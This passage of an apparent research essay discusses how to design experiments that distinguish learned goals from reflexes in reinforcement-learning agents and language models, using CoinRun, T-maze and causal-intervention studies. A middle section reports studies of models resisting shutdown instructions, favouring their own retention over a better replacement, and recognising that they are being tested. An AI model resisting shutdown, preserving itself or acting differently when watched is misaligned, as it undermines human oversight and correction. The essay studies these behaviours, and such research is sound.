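Most hypotheses leave some details unspecified. Suppose we want to know whether an agent has the goal of reaching the coin or only a reflex towards coins. Under either hypothesis, we don't know how near the coin must be to attract the agent. A coin at middle distance might attract it under half the versions of each hypothesis. The result would then give us one bit of information about that distance but none about whether the agent has a goal.

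*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits expected information into these two parts, information about the family of models and information about the parameters within each family. To rank levels by information about the family alone, we average each family's predictions over its unknown parameters and then apply the formula to the averages. Most published tests of goal misgeneralization score low on this measure. In Brown and Young's experiment, for example, a goal's value and a cue's strength predict the same choices for all 276 pairs of objects, so the whole set gives 0 bits about which family is right.

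Intuition is also a poor guide to which test is best. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) ranked 933 possible experiments for comparing two models of how people sort objects into categories. For a classic experiment, Medin and Schaffer had looked for an object that the models would put in different categories, but their experiment came near the bottom third. Its expected information was 0.03 nats per participant (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.08 for the best. The models disagreed only slightly about the chosen object, and the other objects added little information. A level built around one dramatic fork could easily have the same weakness. Small differences along the whole route may give more information in total, if the researchers record the route and not just where the agent ends up.

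A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes one of the listed hypotheses is true. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a separate measure of how well an experiment can detect that the models are wrong. A simple version of the idea is to include some unfamiliar levels on which all the hypotheses make the same prediction. The formula gives such a level 0 bits, but if the agent doesn't behave as predicted there, that is evidence against every hypothesis on the list.

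### A prediction table for CoinRun

The table below applies the procedure to the strip of twenty squares, with four hypotheses about the agent. **It is a hand-worked illustration, not an experimental result.** The last column assumes equally likely hypotheses and no noise, so a level can give at most 2 bits.

| Level | Reach the coin | Reach the wall | Increase horizontal position | Press right, jump at obstacles | Expected information |
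|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training level | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | 0 bits |
| Moved coin: on a ledge above square eight | Climbs to the ledge | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | 0.81 bits |
| Passable wall: open ground beyond it, coin on the same ledge | Climbs to the ledge | Stops at the wall | Runs on through | Runs on through | 1.50 bits |
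| Mirrored level: start at the right, coin and wall at the left | Left-hand end | Left-hand end | Stays at the right | Stays at the right | 1.00 bit |
| End reachable only by first going left: high wall ahead, tunnel entrance behind | Takes the tunnel | Takes the tunnel | Takes the tunnel | Keeps jumping at the high wall | 0.81 bits |

The passable wall is the best level to start with, but neither it nor the mirrored level can separate the last two hypotheses. After an agent has run through the passable wall, the expected information from the mirrored level drops from 1 bit to 0, while the expected information from the detour rises from 0.81 bits to 1. Langosco and colleagues already saw their agent run through such a wall every time it reached one, so the detour is the obvious next test for that agent.

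The mirrored level is also unlike anything in training. An agent that wants the coin may never have learned to run and jump to the left, so staying at the right could be a capability failure. An agent that wants to reach a wall might mistake the right-hand edge for one.

Writing the table also shows that one of the hypotheses is incomplete. "Increase horizontal position" predicts the detour only if the agent will lose ground for a few steps in return for a larger gain later. If the agent never gives up ground, it will jump at the high wall, as the directional rule also predicts, and researchers can't use the detour to distinguish the two hypotheses. They have to choose which version they mean before the run, because otherwise they could explain either result by picking the version that fits.

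In a level with both the detour and the passable wall, the four hypotheses would all predict different behaviour, so a single test could provide the full 2 bits. But if the agent did something unexpected, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

### What the choice of environments can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, provides a mathematical result on how far this approach can go. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why this inference is difficult. The first, *representational unidentifiability*, is only a matter of units. Doubling the reward of every state, or adding 5 to all of them, leaves the agent's best choices the same. No experiment can remove this ambiguity or needs to. The second, *experimental unidentifiability*,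 occurs when two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but lead to the same behaviour in the environment we are observing. Langosco and colleagues see a close parallel in goal misgeneralization, where training never separates the intended goal from the proxy.

Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze. An agent always takes a shortest path to square x, and its path sometimes goes through square y. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y and pass through it whenever that doesn't lengthen its path. Its behaviour in this maze fits both explanations. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent may go out of its way to reach y. In another layout, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.8, for example, a reward seven steps further away is worth 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much, so this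 choice implies that staying at y is worth at least about a fifth as much to the agent as staying at x.

If the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, a few environments are enough. Amin and Singh pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in its current state and moving to the partner state. Its choices show which state of each pair has the higher reward, and repeating this with the winners finds the best state. The same method finds the worst. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds, the experimenter halves the range of possible rewards each time, for all the states at once. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the method needs about 21 environments.

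A real experimenter can usually only make changes such as moving walls. Amin and Singh simulated this on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere. Their algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best maze and settings they found.

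All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, which is nearly the point in dispute. An optimal agent changes its route whenever the walls move, so the method assumes that the agent has a goal, and the experiments can only show which one. An agent that follows the rule "press right, jump at obstacles" would end up at the foot of the high wall on the detour level. The method would imply that it likes being there, even though it runs straight past the same square on an ordinary level.

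A constant reward fits any behaviour. If no other reward fits the agent's behaviour on all the levels, then the agent isn't pursuing any state of the world optimally. It may be following a rule, or it may have a goal and be bad at reaching it. The test works only because Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If we could also reward actions, "one point for pressing right" would explain the rule-follower on every level, and no choice of environments would produce a contradiction. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps a milder form of the optimality assumption, describing inverse reinforcement learning as explaining behaviour that is approximately optimal.

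### Crossing the features

When several features occurred together in training, changing them one at a time can fail to show that the agent depends on them. Suppose an agent runs to the right-hand end of a level whenever it can see either a coin or a wall there. If we remove only the coin or only the wall, it still runs to the end, so neither would seem to matter. To detect the dependence, we need to test the agent on a level with neither.

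A *factorial* design includes every combination of the features' values. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, used the smallest version, with two features and four combinations. Their agents had to find a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze with a floor of either grass or sand. They trained agent A only on mazes with sand and the pill on the left, or grass and the pill on the right, and trained agent B on all four combinations. On the two kinds of maze agent A had trained on, both agents got the pill about 99% of the time. When the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, agent B still got it more than 99% of the time, but agent A went to the correct side only about half the time. The floor type determined agent A's choice in about 99% of cases.

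Crossing the features uses the data efficiently, because every run contributes to the estimate of every feature's average effect. Coin position, wall type, level direction and directness of the route, each with two values, give sixteen combinations. Some of these levels would rank low on expected information, but they are still worth running if the features might interact in a way that none of the hypotheses includes.

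Brown and Young also used a factorial set of objects, varying in colour and shape. Their main model predicted the agents' choices well by giving each colour and shape a value and adding the values. A version that let particular features interact did slightly worse, but it also lacked the main model's allowance for agents confusing one feature with another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interactions.

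We learn only about content when we cross colours and shapes, however many we use. To learn about form, we have to cross the object with the route to it, so that the agent meets each candidate goal both with the direct route open and with it blocked. An agent may well take detours to reach a coin but get to the end of the level only by pressing right, so blocking the route to just one of them would give a misleading answer for the agent as a whole.

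### One agent is a sample of one

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the levels it sees, can produce agents that behave differently in a test. If the claim is about what a training method produces, each training run therefore counts as one observation. Running a thousand episodes with the same agent gives a very precise measurement of that agent's behaviour but very little evidence about the method.

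Suppose that half of all runs produce agents that choose a gem over a line 80% of the time, and the other half produce agents that choose it 20% of the time. The average for the method is 50%. If we estimate this average from k runs with m episodes each, the variance of the estimate is 0.09/k + 0.16/(km). With one run of 1,000 episodes, the standard error is 30 percentage points. With 100 runs of 10 episodes each, the same total, it is about 3 points.

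Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of Maze II, in which a mouse trained on yellow lines had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They found a flaw in the original test. The program shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made the line disappear completely in about half of the levels, but the gem in only about 20%. The mouse may therefore have chosen the gem some of the time because it couldn't see the line.

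Their own version uses 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends and objects in pure colours that stay visible. Training takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made so many runs possible. For each main condition, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. They found that agents stepped on an invisible object on the way to a visible one about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference.

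Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. An experimenter who tested only one agent could have confidently reported a preference for colour or for shape, depending on the agent.

The explanation lies in how the agents receive colour. A picture reaches them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel. In the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while on a black background a red line is invisible. This means that two tests together separate four hypotheses that one test would confuse:

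| What the agent looks for | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow things | Gem | Gem |
| Lines of any colour | Line | Line |
| A line in the green channel | Gem | Line |
| A line in the red channel | Line | Gem |

The original test used only the first pair of objects, so an agent looking for a line in the green channel would have seemed to choose by colour. The table's ideal predictions assume a black background. With textured backgrounds, the red and green lines gave quite different results, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute to the textures' uneven colours. When they retrained the agents on black backgrounds, the two results became much more similar.

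Ramanauskas and Şimşek then checked the explanation agent by agent. If it is right, an agent that prefers a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. The two preferences were correlated, but one accounted for only 56% of the variation in the other. Another result counts against the explanation. Agents trained on a red line against a black background could detect it through only one channel, and a yellow line looks the same in that channel. Yet these agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this result, and they claim to have accounted for only part of the behaviour.

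The choice of channel concerns content. The study provides little evidence about form, because a trained agent needs only about four steps to reach an object in these small mazes. One odd hint about form is that some agents still ended the level in 38 steps on average when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. These agents must have some way of searching that doesn't depend on seeing an object.

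Large numbers of runs also reveal rare agents. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a kind of agent occurs once in 500 runs, the chance of finding at least one is 18% with 100 runs and 1% with five. Brown and Young trained one agent for each sequence of goals, and argue that the many similar sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. That is reasonable for estimating average effects, but with one agent per sequence it is hard to tell whether an unusual agent resulted from its goals or its seed.

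Researchers can't train a frontier language model a hundred times to see how often it acquires a particular goal, but they can test one trained model on many levels or tasks. If that model is the one people will use, the results may be what researchers most need to know. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that findings about one trained model may not hold if its developers train it again with a different seed.

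## Editing one feature of the environment at a time

An environment edit changes one feature of a level and holds the rest fixed. This is the most direct way to find which feature controls the agent's behaviour, but many edits can't show whether the agent pursues that feature or only reacts to it.

### Why watching is not enough

Déletang and colleagues trained agent A in the T-shaped maze with the floor always matching the pill's side, sand for left and grass for right. In these mazes, A goes to the pill nearly every time, and so also to the side that matches the floor. Watching more runs doesn't reveal whether A is seeking the pill or following the floor, because each run supports both explanations equally.

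Let R be the side the pill is on, F the type of floor, and T the end that the agent reaches. We can estimate P(T = left | R = left), the share of runs with the pill on the left in which the agent goes left, by watching the agent. But we want to know P(T = left | do(R = left)), the share of runs in which it goes left when someone puts the pill on the left regardless of the floor.

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, acts on a set of equations, one for each variable in the situation. In A's training mazes, a common cause, the choice of maze type, determines both the pill's side and the floor. The operation do(R = left) replaces the equation for the pill's side with "R = left" and leaves every other equation alone. The pill's position then carries no information about the floor, so if the agent's choice still depends on the pill, the floor can't be the reason.

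The two probabilities differ in only one factor:

watching: P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

setting: P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

The second line is the *adjustment formula*. In A's training mazes, the floor is always sand when the pill is on the left, so the first sum includes only sand. The second gives grass its full weight of about one half. We could calculate the second sum from footage alone if every combination of pill and floor occurred occasionally. But no training maze has grass with the pill on the left, so someone has to build one to observe A's behaviour there.

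Déletang and colleagues did so by starting with one of the two usual mazes, deciding at random whether to move the pill to the other end, and letting the agent run. They also intervened on the floor at random. For comparison, they tested agent B, which they had trained on all four combinations. The estimates use 1,000 runs:

| Condition | Choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, pill on the left | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
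| Watching, pill on the right | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Pill set to the left | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill set to the right | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to the type linked with left | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Floor set to the type linked with right | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The paper's table links grass with left, although its description of A's training links grass with right. One of them must have the labels swapped, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

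Moving the pill from one end to the other changed A's probability of going left by less than one percentage point, compared with 99 points for B. A went left with probability 0.536 when the pill was on the left and 1 − 0.473 = 0.527 when it was on the right, so the 0.536 does not show a slight attraction to the pill. Both figures are near one half because each type of floor came up about half the time.

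The repeated 0.996 probably means that every run succeeded in those combinations. The researchers estimated each probability with a flat prior, which in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. Each combination had about 250 runs, and 250 successes out of 250 would give 251/252, or 0.996.

### What the edit leaves open

The experiment shows that B responds to the pill. B may have the goal of getting the pill, or it may follow the rule "turn towards the pill". Both explanations predict the same choice in all four kinds of maze, because moving the pill changes both what B sees and what B gets. More runs in these mazes would therefore not show which explanation is correct.

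We can separate the two hypotheses by leaving the pill in place and changing the route to it. Suppose the pill is on the left. We block the left arm with a wall and add a passage that leaves the right arm partway along and loops round to the pill. The passage has to start before the end of the right arm because reaching either end finishes the run. An agent that turns towards the pill goes left and stays at the wall. An agent whose goal is the pill, and which can see or discover the maze's layout, goes right, though it may try the left arm first. We should therefore record both its first turn and whether it eventually gets the pill.

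This level needs a control level in which the passage is present but the left arm is open. Both hypotheses predict that B will go left there. If B takes the passage anyway, something about the passage attracts it, and its detour in the first level would be weaker evidence that the pill is its goal.

Experimenters can also make edits in the middle of a run. In their floor-memory experiment, Déletang and colleagues pushed agents across a corridor to test whether the agents were using their position as a memory. The important distinction for separating proxy goals from heuristics is whether an edit changes the link between an action and its outcome or only moves the cue.

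### Gates and keys

Sometimes researchers have a recording of an agent but can't run the agent again. Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with two gated rooms, each containing a red and a green reward. One gate opens at random, and the run ends when the agent takes a reward. In their example, the right-hand gate opens and an unknown agent takes the red reward. They ask whether it would have taken red if the left-hand gate had opened.

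Without a simulator to reset the run and open the other gate, the researchers trained two reference agents, one rewarded for red and one for green, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. After the single observation, the probability that it was the red type was 0.996. The probability that it would also have taken red in the other room was 0.992. This is the 0.996 probability that it was the red type, multiplied by the 0.996 probability that a red-type agent takes red, plus a negligible contribution from the green type.

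That is a lot of confidence to get from one choice, and it depends on there being only two types of agent. If we add a third type that picks colours at random and start with all three equally likely, the same observation gives the red type a probability of only 66%, and the predicted chance that the agent picks red in the other room is 83%. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that such claims need a suitable reference class. Comparison with the reference agents also doesn't establish whether an agent has a learned goal or a heuristic, because a reference agent trained to collect red rewards may itself only be reacting to red.

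Their key-door experiment shows that watching an agent can hide an effect as well as suggest a false one. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent needs a key to open it. They trained an agent, again called A, with both open and closed doors, and agent B with closed doors only. Both get the reward at least 97% of the time.

Having the key roughly doubles how often A gets the reward. When the researchers determined whether A had the key, A got the reward in 97.9% of runs with it and 49.7% without it, as we would expect if about half the doors were closed. A's record doesn't show this effect because A leaves the key behind only when the door is open. When A made the choice, it got the reward in 97.4% of the runs in which it took the key and 98.9% of those in which it didn't.

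The researchers also fixed the door as open or closed. With the door closed, both agents took the key 99.8% of the time. With it open, B still took the key 99.6% of the time, but A took it only 51.3% of the time. We can combine the door's effect on taking the key with the key's effect on the reward to measure how much the door influences the reward through the key. If A took the key as often as it does when the door is open, while the doors remained a mix of open and closed, it would get the reward with probability 0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744. If it took the key as often as it does when the door is closed, the probability would be 0.978. The difference is 0.234 for A and almost zero for B.

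Without the key, B got the reward with an estimated probability of only 0.334, but this is probably weak evidence about B, including about whether it follows a fixed routine and can't use an open door until it has fetched the key. B almost never left the key behind of its own accord. The published figures fit a single open-door run in which it did so and succeeded, and with the flat prior, one success out of one counts as two out of three.

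A fetches the key only when the door is closed. This resembles goal pursuit, but A was trained with both open and closed doors, so the rule "fetch the key if the door is closed" would be enough to explain its behaviour. B may have learned to pursue keys as a goal, or it may have a habit of going to the key before the door. Changing the door can't separate those two explanations, but blocking B's usual route to the key could.

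### The permeable wall and the critic

Langosco and colleagues edited the environment to compare two parts of their CoinRun agent. They trained it with an *actor-critic* method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the reward still to come. Training uses these estimates to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The actor and critic share the layers that process the picture, but the actor doesn't need the critic's estimates to play.

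The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the levels than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the wall.

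If the actor sought out whatever the critic values, it would stay at the end wall even when the wall was permeable, or come back after passing through. Instead, it kept going right every time it reached the permeable wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

This mismatch is a reason not to infer an agent's goal from its value estimates, even when they clearly favour one feature. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor as having learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The mismatch is also evidence against the idea that the agent pursues a goal by choosing actions that lead to situations the critic values. The agent could still have a goal of getting as far right as possible that the critic's estimates don't reflect.

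The test gives weaker evidence against a goal of *touching* the wall than against a goal of staying there, because an agent with the first goal would already have achieved it by the time it walked through. In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin next to the wall, so it never had to learn what to do afterwards. A wall away from the direct route would test for the touching goal better, since an agent heading right would have no reason to visit it.

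### Editing a language model's instructions

A language model's environment is mostly text, so experimenters can edit it by changing the wording. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

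Palisade then added an instruction to allow shutdown. This reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when Palisade specified that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the current task. It fell to 2% when Palisade specified that the instruction took priority over all others.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, clarified the instructions further. According to Thorstad, this eliminated resistance in all three models they tested, even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, published a small replication with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs even though the prompt told it to allow shutdown. It never resisted in another 100 runs with wording based on DeepMind's, although a true rate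 of up to about 3% could also produce that result.

These results count against a self-preservation goal strong enough to override clear instructions. They fit better with models that were trying to finish the maths problems and were unsure which instruction took priority. But a weak self-preservation goal combined with a strong tendency to obey would also go undetected once the instruction was clear enough. The test in which the models expected to be replaced has the same limitation. Mentioning replacement under the ambiguous wording would have been more informative, because the rate had room to rise there.

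The ambiguity explanation is also compatible with the model having a goal. A model that continues its task despite an unexpected interruption may be trying to finish the task, and staying on only as a means to that. In that case, the wording determines which goal the model adopts for the session. But the wording could instead determine which of several learned responses the model produces, so the edit again identifies what controls the behaviour without showing whether the behaviour comes from a goal or a heuristic. Asking for shutdown only after the task is finished would help show which goal the model has, if it has one, because a model whose goal is to finish the task would then have no reason to resist, while a model whose goal is to keep running still would.

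It can also be unclear who is giving an instruction. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of seven newer models working on tasks, with and without a way for the model to verify that the request came from its operator. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, non-compliance fell from 47.5% without verification to 11.7% with it for Qwen 3.8 27B, and from 23.0% to 0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. These two models were also the hardest to stop with an unauthorised request planted in a file, which suggests that some of their non-compliance was caution about unverified text.

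In recorded sessions with real developers, only 1.4% of responses were non-compliant, but 60.8% of those came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so verification doesn't explain all the non-compliance. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason, but such statements are weak evidence of the cause. For example, *Thought Branches* (2025) had four models regenerate parts of their reasoning in a scenario that tests for harmful behaviour, and sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the final decision.

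Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, made a more controlled edit by changing the role they assigned to the model. They presented benchmark scores for a deployed system and a slightly better candidate, and asked the model whether to replace the deployed system. The model answered twice with the same scores, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the deployed system when assigned that role, but replacing it when assigned the role of the candidate.

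Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 the highest, at 77.7%. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also produce the opposite reversal just as often, and that reversal was extremely rare. The role therefore clearly affects the recommendation. It is less clear whether the model is trying to preserve itself, because a model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns it would do the same. We could test this by casting the model as a salesperson for one of the systems, which would give it a side to argue for without threatening its existence.

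### When an edit changes more than one thing

The wording studies show how hard it is to change only one feature. As Thorstad describes it, the DeepMind clarification also told the models *how* to let themselves be shut down. A model might have failed to comply because it prioritised the maths, or because it didn't know what to do. If both sentences are added together, we can't tell which one made the difference. BlueDot's replication changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions at once, so it confirms that the combined changes work but doesn't show which of them is responsible.

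Biyani and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. The version with verification adds a trusted operator, a signature, an extra action and a reminder that the action exists. Their six types of shutdown request also differ in more than tone. With verification available, non-compliance in all three sets of tasks was lowest after the message that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This would make sense if models resist shutdown in order to finish their work. But that message is also the only one of the six that never explicitly tells the model to stop, so it differs in two respects from a shutdown request made during a task that still matters.

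Comparing models can introduce the same confusion. Migliarini and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the self-preservation rate. For gpt-oss-20b, they changed only the reasoning setting, and the rate fell from 69.8% at the lowest setting to 37.9% at the highest. For Qwen3-30B, they compared the Instruct and Thinking versions, which had rates of 76.6% and 33.2%. Those versions were trained differently, so the second result could have causes other than the amount of reasoning.

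Researchers can use a sham edit as a control, such as adding a sentence of the same length that doesn't affect the priority of the instructions, or moving a game object that is irrelevant under every hypothesis. If the sham edit changes behaviour as much as the real one, the agent is probably reacting to novelty or to some side effect of editing. When an edit has two parts, a factorial design can separate their effects.

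### Edits far from the training distribution

An edit can also leave the agent unable to act well, which is easy to mistake for a lack of interest. In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect a reward placed anywhere in a square room, and a second to collect a reward placed only in the southern quarter. When they moved the reward around the room, the first agent collected it at least 98% of the time. The second collected it 98.6% of the time in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

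The intermediate results show that the second agent often leaves the south to collect a reward nearby, which makes it less plausible that its only goal was to be in the south. Someone who tested it only with the reward in the north might have drawn that conclusion. Déletang and colleagues attribute the decline to distance from the southern quarter, but distance can't be the whole explanation. East and west are equally far from that quarter, and the 20-point gap between them is too large to be chance with about 250 runs in each position.

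A graded series of edits is more informative than one extreme edit. The first agent is also useful because it shows that a similar network can reach the reward in every position. Researchers should also record where the agent goes when it fails. Going straight to the south suggests a location proxy, while getting stuck halfway suggests a capability failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used proxy returns for a similar purpose.

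### Models that recognise a test

Editing a scenario may reveal to a language model that it is being tested. If its behaviour changes, the cause could then be either the feature the researchers meant to edit or the signs of a test. For example, a sudden shutdown notice in the middle of a maths exercise could make the exercise look contrived, and a model might treat the notice as part of the puzzle.

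Current models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed-source models, the newest scored highest. The scores measure what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they consider while working on a task.

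The effect of recognition on behaviour is less certain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several studies with mixed results. In one study, strengthening or weakening a model's internal sense of being tested changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In a third, similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers.

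A model that doesn't mention a test may still have detected it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish tests from real use internally, at least in some layers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

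One response is to make tests more realistic. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise shutdown tests built from real developers' conversations than tests built from benchmark tasks. However, their method can insert the request into a transcript from a different model. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript affects how much it looks like a test, and that having the tested model rewrite the last few messages didn't remove the effect. Ideally, the tested model should produce the transcript itself.

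Researchers can also test both the original and the edited instructions in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If clearer wording reduces resistance equally in both, recognition of the test is unlikely to be the main reason. If it reduces resistance only in the artificial setting, the researchers may have measured how the model behaves when it recognises a test. The comparison fails if the model recognises both settings as tests, so researchers also need to measure how readily it recognises each one.

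## Changing what the agent sees and changing what is true

Moving the pill in a T-shaped maze changes both where it is and what the agent sees, so an agent that pursues pills behaves like one that pursues the sight of pills. An experimenter with access to the game's code can change the two separately. An *observation intervention* changes what the agent sees but not the game's state, for example by drawing a coin on the screen where there is none. A *state intervention* changes the game's state, and the agent detects the change only through its normal observations, if at all.

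### From the state to the action

Déletang and colleagues describe the interaction between an agent and its world with four equations:

state: wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)

observation: oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)

memory: mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)

action: aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

The state depends on the previous state and the agent's last action, and it produces the observation. The observation updates the agent's memory, and the memory determines the action. The seed ω supplies all the random numbers.

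The state does not appear in the equation for the action. If we replace mₜ with M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω), and do the same for each earlier memory back to the start, the action becomes a function of the initial memory, the observations o₁ to oₜ and the agent's random numbers. The agent will therefore take the same next action in any two worlds that have given it the same observations, even if their states differ. In statistical terms, the observation history *screens off* the state from the action.

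Suppose someone replaces the coin in the strip of twenty squares with a perfect image of a coin, and the agent runs to it as before. This doesn't show that the agent cares only about appearances, because an agent or a person who wanted only real coins would do the same. A change in the state can alter the agent's next action only by first altering an observation, and the agent may be reacting to that observation. So no single-step test can show that an agent cares about the state rather than the appearance.

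The argument assumes that the world affects the agent only through its observations. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an environment where this is false. An agent on its way to some gold can drink whisky, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its actions become random. The whisky changes the agent's behaviour directly, but that change is no evidence of what the agent cares about.

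### Where an agent keeps what it has seen

The observation history matters only as far as the agent retains it. Déletang and colleagues' floor-memory experiment shows how much difference this makes.

The agent starts at the foot of a wide corridor that ends in a left and a right arm. A floor tile at the start indicates where the reward is, with grass for left and sand for right. The agent sees only one tile around its body, so it can't see the starting tile or the reward from the far end of the corridor. Two agents, one with an internal memory and one without, almost always reached the reward. The researchers suspected that an agent might be using the nearest wall as a reminder, so they pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor and let it continue.

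| Cue and treatment | Correct arm | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | Left | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | Right | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right-hand wall | Left | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left-hand wall | Right | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent without memory had been walking along the wall on the side of the reward. After the push, it saw what it would normally see after the other cue, and it usually went to the wrong arm. The agent with memory went to the correct arm as reliably as before.

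This is good evidence about where each agent stores the cue, which the first two rows could not have shown, but it is poor evidence about goals. The agent with memory may be pursuing the reward, or it may be following the rule "after grass, turn left at the end", which the push doesn't interfere with. Secretly moving the reward to the other arm after the agent saw the cue would not have separated these explanations either, because the agent would have set off for the wrong arm just as reliably under both.

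The other agent's failure isn't evidence against its having a goal either. After the push, it received no input that indicated which cue it had seen. For an agent that can't remember, keeping to one wall is a sensible way to pursue the reward.

### Changing the pixels or changing the game

Researchers often use *saliency maps* to study what a game-playing agent sees. These heat maps show which regions of a picture most affect the network's output. One way to make them is to blur or mask small regions and record how much the output changes. But the altered picture may be one the game could never produce, and then the network's response to it may not mean much.

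Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish three kinds of intervention according to what changes besides the pixels:

| Kind | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adding noise that people can't see but that changes the network's output |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Unchanged | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
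| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" manipulation unintentionally changes relevant things besides its target. Whether a manipulation counts as fat-hand depends on the concept in question. For example, moving a wall of bricks sideways preserves the concept "gap in the bricks" but changes the distance from the ball to the gap.

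Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers to see how well researchers support claims based on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three claims, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to see what result could refute this.

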